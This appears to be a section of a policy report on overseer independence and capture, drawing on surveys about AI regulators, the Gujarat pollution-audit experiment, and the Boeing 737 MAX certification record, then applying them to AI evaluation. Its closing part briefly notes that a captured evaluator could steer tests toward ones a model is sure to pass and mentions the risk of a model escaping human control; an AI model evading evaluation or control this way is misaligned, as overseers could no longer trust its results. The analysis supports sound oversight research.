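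Rozas and Pérez-Durán, in *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, tested parts of a regulator's design with a representative sample of 1,200 people in Spain. They described possible EU agencies that differed in which member states and interest groups were represented on their management boards and ethics committees, and in whether their decisions were binding. This could show whether people trust an agency more when it can enforce its conclusions, which is an important part of independence. The abstract does not report results.

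The largest experiment with published results covers more general choices. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between two proposals at a time for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal gave priority to either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

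People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. They preferred government control over company control by only about three points. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government control, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, people had no clear preference between the two on AI in the workplace.

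Self-regulation is the most obvious case of an overseer that lacks independence, so a three-point penalty is surprisingly small. People cared much more about the aim of the rules, much as the Swedish participants in Esaiasson and colleagues' experiments cared more about the outcome than the procedure. But a company could easily declare safety as its aim while keeping control of the rules. These figures suggest that a proposal for self-regulation in the name of safety would be more popular than one for government control in the name of innovation.

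The comparison has limits. "Safety" and "innovation" are opposing goals that most people understand, while "government" and "technology companies" may each bring to mind good and bad examples. The proposals also left out features such as publishing findings, which had a much larger effect in Jaffe and colleagues' experiment on election audits. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI had no clear relation to trust in government, so some people who want regulation must doubt the government that would probably carry it out.

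*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a similar mixture of demand for oversight and doubt about who should run AI systems among Americans. It draws on a survey of 2,000 adults, conducted in March and April 2025 through a nationally representative panel run by RAND, a research organisation. Asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 48% gave the maximum score of 10 and 78% gave 6 or more. Asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who chose a form of governance, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership.

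For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, and their odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. One interpretation is that people who worry about AI prefer bodies in which several parties can watch each other.

The survey question was about who should run AI, not who should check it. Sargent and colleagues chose this wording because they thought the public would find it easier to answer than an abstract question about governance. But running AI conflicts with checking it, since a partnership that did both would be reviewing its own work. The survey is better evidence of how few institutions Americans trust with powerful AI than of which auditor they would believe.

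### Polls about independent oversight

Most people favour independence when pollsters ask about it directly. In a nationally representative British poll for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers (CIR Magazine, *Public support independent AI regulation*). In December 2025, the institute's Imogen Parker contrasted the public's wish for binding rules with the lighter approach of the British government and the EU (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). In an earlier survey of 3,513 people, 72% said they would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% in 2023 (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*).

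American opinion is similar. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Of those polled, 89% agreed that the most powerful models should have to undergo independent third-party review. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety tests, and 81% thought the government should be able to block a dangerous system. Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers.

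These figures show that people like the idea of independence, but not that they can tell whether a body is independent. Few people would say they want a regulator that wasn't independent, and the questions didn't mention any drawbacks or alternatives. The British question also combined independence with enforcement powers, so the 89% doesn't show how much support each would have alone. A company could set up a body, call it independent and cite these polls as evidence that it was giving the public what it wanted.

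Support also falls when people are asked about a specific overseer. While the US government and Anthropic were publicly in dispute over a new model, Verasight asked which of the two people trusted more to judge the safety of AI models. Only 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither. Some of those people might have trusted an independent reviewer, but the question did not offer one.

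Americans were also suspicious of companies' motives. Only 9% believed that AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. This suspicion might make people question an overseer that a company had created. But the suspicion is general, and someone who distrusts every company-backed overseer can't tell a captured one from an honest one any better than someone who trusts them all.

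### Stated and actual independence

The experiments on who should check AI vary what people read about an overseer's independence. None of the surveys and experiments on AI labels, audits and regulators described here tests whether people notice undisclosed capture.

Stated independence is what an overseer, a company or a researcher tells people about the overseer's independence, and it may differ from actual independence. A fictional certifier has only stated independence, so an experiment that uses one can show that people value independence when they know about it, but it cannot find an effect of actual independence, however many people take part.

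Claims of independence, like visible procedure, help people only if captured overseers cannot easily imitate them. Let *D* be the rise in trust when people read that an overseer is independent. Let *p* be the share of truly independent overseers that present themselves this way, and *q* the share of captured ones that do. If people have only the statement to go on, then:

Average trust in independent overseers − average trust in captured overseers = (*p* − *q*) × *D*

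Suppose that *D* is 0.6 points, as large as the gap between government and commercial certifiers in Blösser and Weihrauch's survey. If every independent overseer and 95% of captured ones claim independence, people will trust the independent ones more by only 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 points. If only 20% of captured overseers can make the claim, the difference rises to 0.48 points. The experiments estimate *D* but not *q*, the share of captured overseers that claim independence, and how far trust is warranted depends just as much on *q*.

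A captured overseer that follows every rule can truthfully describe its charter and reviews, so *q* is likely to be high even where false claims are forbidden.

The experiments can still help predict how people might react once capture becomes public. People place a low value on self-audits, which suggests that many care about independence when they know whether an auditor has it, at least if they can compare options. If they did not, exposing a captured auditor would achieve little. But learning that a trusted auditor had served the company's interests for years is different from reading from the start that a company audits itself. That news could cause a much sharper loss of trust, as the disappointment with unreliable certified systems suggests, or people could dismiss it out of loyalty to an institution they know.

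Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) come closer to the problem of hidden failure with a simulated market in which some AI systems were of low quality. They varied how common those systems were and how much information about them people received, and compared people's choices with those of a rational model that follows Bayes' rule. Participants could unknowingly rely on a bad system, rather than only read a description of one. However, they were judging AI systems, not the bodies that certify them.

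Researchers could adapt this design by adding a certifier that earns more when it passes bad products. Participants would see its charter, its verdicts and some of the products' later failures, but not the payments. A second group would see an honest certifier with the same charter. If both groups trusted their certifier equally after many rounds, the first group would have failed to notice that its certifier was captured. Researchers could also show some participants the certifier's internal discussions, since an AI company's employees may see warnings that the public does not.

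## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: measuring how far a correct procedure misled

To tell whether people trust a captured certifier too much, a researcher needs to know when the certifier is wrong. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares the pollution that auditors reported at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat with the pollution that independent engineers measured there soon afterwards. The researchers also changed who chose and paid some of the auditors, to test whether dependence on the plants was distorting the reports. The experiment measured how accurate the audits were, but not how much anyone trusted them.

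### An audit system with strict rules

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit as well as the board's inspections, which were believed to have failed. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report in a standard format to the plant and the board.

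The rules were strict on paper. An audit team needed four members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report and void that auditor's reports on other plants. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

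Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and 3ie, which supported the research, says in its summary, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, that civil society doubted them too. The price of an audit gave them good reason. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200), but Duflo and colleagues estimated that an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

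The people who knew how the audit system worked had little trust in it, despite its full set of rules. But the board could not tell from their general distrust which plants were breaking the limits. The board reviewed the reports mostly as a formality, and industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

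The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for these audits. Chance put 233 of them under a reformed system for the audits of 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
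3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew that this might happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

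To score accuracy, the researchers first calculated a difference for each pollutant:

d = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of re-check readings

They averaged *d* separately for the water pollutants and the air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the engineers agreed.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the ordinary system. Nobody had told the auditors there that a re-check was possible, so their reports show how they behaved when they did not expect one. A final survey, about six months after the last audits, measured pollution at 408 of the plants.

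### Reported and actual pollution

The gap was widest for suspended particulate matter, the small particles in chimney smoke, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the re-checks showed that 59% did.

A passing report on particles was therefore almost worthless. According to the re-checks, 41% of plants were within the limit, and auditors passed 93%. Even if auditors never failed a clean plant, the chance that a plant with a passing report was really within the limit was:

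P(within limit | reported within limit) ≤ 41 ÷ 93 = 44%

An official who ignored the report and knew only the average for all plants would have put the chance that a plant complied at 41%. Across all pollutants, a passing report raised that chance from 56% to at most 66%.

Pollution varies from day to day, but random variation would have made auditors' readings too high about as often as too low. Temporary cleaning is a better innocent explanation, though it can't account for much of the gap. Auditors came by appointment and the engineers did not, so plants could have cleaned up for the audit. Plants elsewhere may well do this. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of what other industries' audits can teach AI auditors, cites a study of 205 English hospitals that patients found cleaner during periods of inspection. But auditors in Gujarat's reformed system also came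 by appointment, and most of the gap disappeared there.

### Readings just below the limit

The false reporting is also visible in the auditors' own figures. Under the ordinary system, 73% of their particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The table compares this with the re-checks and the reformed system. The percentages for all pollutants are calculated from the regression estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

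| Share of readings | Ordinary system, auditors | Ordinary system, re-checks | Reformed system, auditors | Reformed system, re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, all pollutants | 15.5% | 44.3% | 33.1% | 38.5% |
| Just below the limit, all pollutants | 36.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 9.4% |
| Just below the limit, particles | 73.0% | 18.9% | 39.1% | 14.5% |

Clustering of this kind could occur without anyone lying. Plants might do just enough to stay legal because cleaning up costs money, or a captured regulator might have set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, true pollution would also cluster below the limit, but the re-checks found that it didn't.

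The re-checks also found more very low particle readings than the auditors had reported, so auditors were making some clean plants look dirtier than they were. This makes little sense as a favour to the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a reading just under the limit than to take a proper sample. Such a reading was also less likely to attract the board's attention than a very low one.

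The board could have checked for this clustering at any time, using only the reports it already had. The pattern of reported figures is therefore a useful first test of a group of auditors. But it could not have shown which readings were false, and auditors who knew about the test could have spread their invented figures more naturally. Re-measurement is more expensive but much harder for auditors to cheat, as long as the people doing it are honest. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors if the study had run longer than two years.

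### The same auditors, more honest reports

Auditors under the ordinary system overstated compliance by 28.8 percentage points. The reform cut this by 23.4 points, or 81%. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, so those that did might not have been typical. When the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated reduction fell to 19 points. Some false reporting remained, mainly for water pollutants.

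To test whether the reform had merely attracted more honest auditors, Duflo and colleagues looked at the firms that worked under both systems, which included 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they audited a plant in the reformed system. Their qualifications, certificates and report forms were the same in both, so an outsider could not have used these to tell which of a firm's reports to believe.

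That comparison uses only what auditors reported. The researchers also compared the same firms' reports with the re-checks, which accounts for any real change in pollution. The estimate again favoured the reform but was less certain (p = 0.12), because far fewer readings had a matching re-check.

Plants responded to the more accurate audits by polluting less. In the final survey, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system, almost entirely because of cleaner waste water. But the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be penalized if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70% where they found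 it above ten times the limit.

A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of the difference in average pollution. The difference shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the reformed system got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would have worked alone. An auditor who was paid more but not supervised could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Re-checks would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

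When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. The researchers did not randomise this change, so something else that happened at the same time could have contributed to the rise. There are also tentative signs that re-checks had their own effect. Audit firms that had recently had a reading re-checked became more accurate at plants in the ordinary system, presumably because they realised that someone might be checking there too.

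Higher pay alone is a poor explanation for the more honest audits. Firms that worked under both systems could have spent the extra income on better audits in both, but they were more honest only in the reformed one. The researchers also estimate that proper measurement raised an auditor's costs by about 26,000 rupees, while the reform raised the average payment by only 21,000.

A later reform in Italy changed who chose the auditor without changing the rules on pay. Italian municipalities must have professional auditors review their budgets, and mayors used to control the appointments. A 2011 law replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw, which took effect in each municipality when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) used data on 5,603 municipalities to compare those that had switched with those still waiting.

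Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, 57% of them won a second term and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, each figure was about 1% or lower. Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9% without cutting spending. Their revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20%, mostly from taxing property that had previously escaped the tax rather than from raising rates.

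These results suggest that taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party matters even without paying auditors for accuracy or raising their fees. The improvement was larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment, which fits the idea that these auditors had been trying to please the mayor. But the random draw also brought in new auditors and broke local friendships, and Vannutelli finds signs that both contributed. The study also has no equivalent of Gujarat's re-checks. It measures the health of municipal budgets, which auditors could improve through better advice as well as stricter checking, so it cannot show how many of the old reports were misleading.

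Research on other audits has found similar problems. Raji and colleagues cite studies in which car owners who could choose their inspector picked lenient ones, and an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which auditors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. In a separate paper, however, the Gujarat researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under the ordinary system. Some plants evidently wanted to know how much they were polluting, or to have a report that the board would believe.

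### Keeping the reform in place

Gujarat adopted much of the reform across the state in 2015. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the board can decide who audits whom. Plants pay a fixed amount. 3ie reports that academic auditors also re-check the work. Neither account gives figures on how accurate the audits have been since 2015.

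India's national rules are less clear. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, require random assignment of auditors to projects. But they also list among auditors' duties audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company behind the project, and they leave fees to later guidelines. The rules treat disclosing confidential project information without permission as professional misconduct. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, warns that gaps in transparency and the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

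In December 2019, large Italian municipalities regained part of their lost control over auditors when they negotiated with the national government for the power to appoint the head of their audit committee. An audited party has a strong reason to keep asking for such control back, and few members of the public are likely to notice a change in an appointment rule.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

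AI developers mostly choose and pay their outside evaluators, as Gujarat's plants did, so evaluators face a similar temptation to be lenient. Some sellers of AI hiring tools have also shaped their own audits. Raji and colleagues describe how Pymetrics helped to frame its auditors' questions. HireVue commissioned its own audit, controlled its scope and handled all public communication of the results. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the work, and they cite the Gujarat experiment in support. Brundage and colleagues call for standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

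Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do much the same job, and more volunteered for the reformed system than were needed. Qualified AI evaluators are scarce, and a newcomer may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client takes a lot of work to understand. Vannutelli found that the Italian reform worked better with more expert auditors, so an independent evaluator who knows too little might be a poor replacement for a compliant one who knows the company well.

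A bigger difference is that pollution has an agreed measure and a legal limit, while many AI safety claims have neither a standard measure nor a threshold. The auditors and the engineers used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large, systematic gap between their readings was evidence of false reporting. If a developer states that its model refuses at least 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, a second evaluator could repeat the test and get a comparable number. But if the developer states that the risk of its model escaping human control is low, two honest evaluators could disagree, so a disagreement would not show that either was captured. Raji and colleagues advise auditors to replace broad questions, such as whether a system is biased, with precise ones, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of housing law. More claims could then be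 rechecked, but the precise questions may leave out what people most want to know.

An AI system can change so quickly that, as Brundage and colleagues note, an accurate conclusion about it may become misleading within days or weeks. A re-check ten days later, as in Gujarat, might test an effectively different product unless the developer had kept a copy of the original.

Searching for clustering requires many comparable readings. In Gujarat, hundreds of plants each reported on about seven pollutants in three seasons a year. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and if each reports a handful of results against its own thresholds, a suspicious pattern would be hard to tell from chance.

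Even accurate AI audits might not change what developers do if the findings go only to the developer, or to a regulator that cannot impose penalties. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the board could shut them down and often did.

Even if AI had agreed measures, a re-check would still miss any problem that the original tests did not cover. Gujarat's auditors broke the rules by reporting false numbers, and a second measurement exposed them. A captured AI evaluator would not need to falsify anything if the developer could steer it towards tests that the model was sure to pass. Repeating those tests would only confirm the results. An honest evaluator can leave a similar gap by accident. Raji and colleagues recount that until 2019, the US standards agency's regular tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups. The systems were later found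 to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Repeating the earlier tests perfectly would not have revealed this. To find out which tests an evaluator avoided, and why, an outsider may have to ask the people who were there when the company and the evaluator agreed on the tests.

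## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration: what employees knew before the public did

People who took part in decisions about Boeing's 737 MAX left an unusually full record. Two of the airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had certified the aircraft in March 2017, and Boeing's own employees had done much of the checking. Later inquiries uncovered internal surveys, emails and test results that show some of what employees thought of the oversight while the public knew almost nothing about it.

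### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

American law lets the FAA delegate parts of its certification work to a manufacturer, which sets up a unit of its own employees to approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. Boeing called the engineers in this role authorized representatives. Boeing pays them, but according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, completed in February 2024 by a panel of outside and FAA experts, they are legally distinct from the company while they do this work and must act independently of it.

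Many of these engineers also helped to design what they checked, which financial auditors call self-review. Boeing warned in its training slides of conflict when engineers have to develop the company's proposals and then approve them. The House Transportation Committee printed the slides in the record of a 2019 hearing.

In principle, the FAA delegates routine work and keeps new or safety-critical designs for itself. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, found that Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX in 2013 and for 79 of 91 by November 2016.

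### A compliant aircraft that crashed

The MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and in both crashes false readings set it off repeatedly.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Its pilots tried single activations in a simulator and found they could recover, so Boeing rated the danger in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Under Boeing's procedures and the FAA's rules, that rating meant the company did not have to examine the failure in its system safety assessment. Nobody simulated several failures at once, or the alarms they would cause together. In another test, Boeing found that pilots typically reacted to a runaway in about four seconds, but that a delay of more than ten seconds would be catastrophic.

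After the first crash, Boeing reviewed this work and told the FAA that all the documents supporting MCAS's certification were compliant. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary largely agreed. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, which did not require them to test MCAS for combinations of mechanical and human failure. An inspector who compared the files with the rules would therefore have found little wrong, even though the assumption about how pilots would react was mistaken.

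According to the House Transportation Committee, some Boeing engineers asked in June 2016 what faulty sensor data would do to MCAS and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Their colleagues did not adequately address these concerns. The committee also found several cases where authorized representatives knew of important safety information but did not pass it to the FAA, because no rule required them to.

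### What the delegated staff reported in 2016

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its delegated staff about "undue pressure", which included threats, too little time and going from colleague to colleague to find one who would approve something. By 28 November, 523 people had answered. The slides do not give the number invited, so the response rate is unknown. The unit had more than 1,000 members in 2024. If it was about as large in 2016, roughly half of its members or fewer took part.

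| Statement in the survey | Agreed |
|---|---|
| "I understand the process for reporting undue pressure" | 97% |
| "I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure" | 39% |
| I have experienced undue pressure from beyond my direct reporting structure | 24% |
| I am confident that the process will deal effectively with an issue I raise | 82% |
| I am concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure | 29% |
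| The FAA treats me fairly and professionally | 98% |

The 39% became the best-known figure, but the House report says this share had "experienced" undue pressure, which is stronger than the wording of the survey question. The 24% is closer to that description, though it excludes pressure from respondents' own managers. Still, about 200 people had perceived potential pressure, 80% of them more than once.

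Of the same people, 82% were confident that the process would work, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they used it. These figures add up to 111%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 11% held both views. Some may have trusted the officials who handled complaints but not their own managers.

The FAA asked similar questions when it interviewed about 50 authorized representatives between August 2016 and January 2017. By Boeing's account, it found no case of undue pressure that the company had left unaddressed. If the survey's rate held for these 50, about 20 of them would have perceived potential pressure. The FAA's result sounds far more reassuring than the survey's, but the two are compatible, because a case could count as addressed once someone had processed the complaint, and survey respondents commented that they often handled such situations themselves.

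The public learned of the survey almost three years later. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* (2019), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that an individual gave the House committee the survey, which Boeing had not included in the documents it formally handed over.

### What the regulator's own staff reported

After the second crash, the FAA hired the research organisation MITRE to survey its aviation safety staff. FlightGlobal reports that about 25% of the 7,100 employees responded between October 2019 and February 2020. MITRE also interviewed 17 executives and labour leaders and ran focus groups.

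According to the House report, 43% of respondents thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately. In the service that certifies aircraft, the figure was 54%, and 56% believed that outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety. *After Report Confirms Industry Pressure, Cantwell Calls on Sec. Chao to Reform*, from Senator Cantwell's office, adds that front-line staff feared retribution if they reported safety problems. *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers* reports that respondents nevertheless thought the agency's new head, Steve Dickson, was showing a commitment to safety.

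The low response rate leaves the views of the whole staff very uncertain. If *r* is the share who responded, *s* the share of respondents who were critical, and *u* the unknown share of critics among everyone else, then:

Share of all staff who were critical = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

A quarter of those surveyed responded (*r* = 0.25), and 43% of respondents objected to the FAA's delegation (*s* = 0.43), so the share of everyone surveyed who objected could be anywhere from 11% to 86%. The extremes are unlikely, but if non-respondents were half as likely to object as respondents, the true figure would be about 27%.

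A bigger problem is that these employees answered after two crashes and during a congressional investigation, so their answers cannot show what they thought of the FAA when it certified the MAX. Only Boeing's survey came early enough to count as a warning.

### The public and foreign regulators

The available polls of the public also came after the crashes, and they were about flying on the MAX rather than trust in the FAA. They show that most people paid little attention. In spring 2019, Ipsos (2019) found that only half of Americans were familiar with the crashes. When asked what mattered most in buying a ticket, 57% chose the price and 3% the aircraft's maker or model.

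People who were thinking about the crashes were much warier. *Survey finds 1 in 5 will never be comfortable flying the MAX* (Creedy, 2019) reports a Barclays survey of 1,756 people in Europe and North America who flew at least once a year. Only 19% said they would be comfortable boarding a MAX as soon as it returned to service, and 21% thought they never would be. Ipsos (2020) polled 1,005 American adults in December 2020, shortly before US airlines began flying the MAX again. *U.S. fliers less familiar with Boeing 737 MAX crashes two years on* (Kahn and Rucinski, 2020) reports that 39% were familiar with the crashes, and that more than half would probably avoid the aircraft once they knew about the crashes.

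People may not behave at an airport as they tell pollsters they will. INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020) discusses similar survey answers but predicts in its headline that the aircraft would fly full.

Foreign regulators showed their trust in the FAA mainly through their decisions. Before the crashes, they let their airlines fly the MAX, and a Malaysian carrier was the first to put it into service. After the second crash, China grounded it on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. This suggests that foreign regulators had stopped relying on the FAA's judgement about the MAX. But they were reacting to two similar accidents within five months, and had not necessarily learned anything new about the FAA's independence.

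### Whether employees judged the oversight better

Some Boeing employees knew more than the public because they had identified the danger in MCAS more than two years before the first crash. It is less clear whether employees as a group were better than the public at judging how far to trust the oversight. In the 2016 survey of delegated staff, 82% were confident in the complaints process, but the answers to questions about experience gave more cause for concern. An outsider who asked these staff only about trust would have formed a good impression of the system.

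Even the answers about experience did not point to the MAX. In their comments, respondents raised concerns about the 787 and Boeing's Commercial Airplane Services. They also named workload and schedules as sources of pressure, common complaints in many workplaces.

The 39% figure in Boeing's survey would be strong evidence of weak oversight only if the figure were much lower at manufacturers with sound oversight. The House committee's report can't be used to make that comparison, because the committee investigated no other company's delegated unit. People read Boeing's survey because two aircraft had crashed, and companies whose products never failed may have similar surveys that outsiders haven't seen.

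In June and July 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and a rushed schedule were endangering safety, and urged him to stop production. Boeing kept increasing production, and the first crash came three months later. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash. He may well have been right about the factory, but it is easy in hindsight to mistake his warning for a prediction of the failure that killed people.

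### Whether delegation was at fault

Official inquiries disagreed about whether delegation contributed to the crashes. The House report blames excessive delegation and calls the result regulatory capture. The transportation secretary's committee considered delegation appropriate and effective. KCUR's *Report Defends Thorough Work Done Certifying Boeing 737 MAX, Suggests Changes* notes that the committee found no evidence that less delegation by the FAA would have changed the outcome of the certification.

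Its main argument is that the FAA reviewed the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years before delegating their approval. If FAA engineers accepted the same assumptions about pilots, keeping final approval with the FAA might have changed nothing. The House committee's best reply is that Boeing's representatives did not tell the FAA everything they knew. Delegation can leave crucial information inside the company even when the regulator's engineers are competent and honest. It is uncertain whether those engineers would have rejected MCAS if they had known more.

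Neither inquiry was neutral. Staff from one party wrote the House report, though they had some 600,000 pages of records to draw on. The secretary's committee called its approach "collaborative, not investigatory" and did not try to find fault. Senator Maria Cantwell objected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020) that the secretary's committee had defended a system that clearly needed improvement.

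The House report's evidence of capture includes a case in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cable in case an engine broke apart. The managers gave technical reasons for a decision that looks like a favour to Boeing. In a reply that the House Transportation Committee also printed, they argued that changing flight controls with an excellent record could create new dangers. They added that the review board itself put the chance of a catastrophe at about three in ten billion per flight. The case suggests capture but does not prove it by the standard of Carpenter and Moss, who require evidence of deliberate action by the industry.

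The FAA has good reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers usually know its aircraft better than anyone in government, and aviation authorities around the world rely on them. The workload is also large. From 2013 to 2017, the FAA issued more than 4,000 certificates for modifications to existing designs and more than 10,000 approvals for new parts. To do all of this itself, it would have to hire many of the same scarce experts.

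The secretary's committee also cites a fall in airline deaths from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. This is weak evidence for delegation, because training and technology improved over the same period. The 2019 figure also cannot include the MAX crashes, both of which happened in that fiscal year. With about a billion passengers a year, their 346 deaths alone would come to roughly 35 per 100 million.

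### Reforms on paper

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that strengthened the FAA's oversight and ordered the expert review that ended in 2024. Also in 2020, the FAA accepted that Boeing's new safety management system met the relevant standards. Boeing moved its delegated unit away from the design engineers and business units in 2021, and appointed an ombudsperson for the unit's members in 2022.

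The expert panel then tested these changes by asking employees about them. It conducted more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, and studied seven surveys by Boeing and its unions. The FAA's report gives no percentages. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before the interviews, which may have made them more guarded.

The panel found that Boeing's written procedures followed the official frameworks, but many employees could not explain them. Some engineers in the delegated unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so their independence had changed only "on paper". The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. Employees doubted that Boeing's confidential reporting system was anonymous and preferred to take problems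 to their managers.

An inspector who checked only the new organisation chart would have missed most of this. Interviews let the panel compare specific claims, such as who supervised whom, with what employees experienced.

In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, a short statement from September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including one that FAA managers consult their own staff before settling a dispute with Boeing. The agency still delegates some certification work to Boeing, and in September 2025 it announced that the company could again issue the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA.

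### Employees as witnesses at AI companies

The argument for delegation may be even stronger for AI, because few people outside the leading companies understand their newest systems. A government that relied on a developer's safety staff would gain their expertise, but it would also depend on people whose pay and promotion the developer controls. Boeing's case suggests that the government should at least require these staff to report serious concerns directly to the regulator.

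Surveys of safety staff at AI companies would be harder to interpret than Boeing's. A safety team may be so small that managers could guess who gave which answer, and only a few companies are similar enough to compare. Employees who speak publicly, as some have about OpenAI's safety committees, are also a self-selected group. Investigators could check the Boeing engineers' concerns about MCAS against flight data from two crashes, but it may take years for an event to show whether employees who warn that an AI overseer is too weak were right.

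## OpenAI's safety committees and what its employees say

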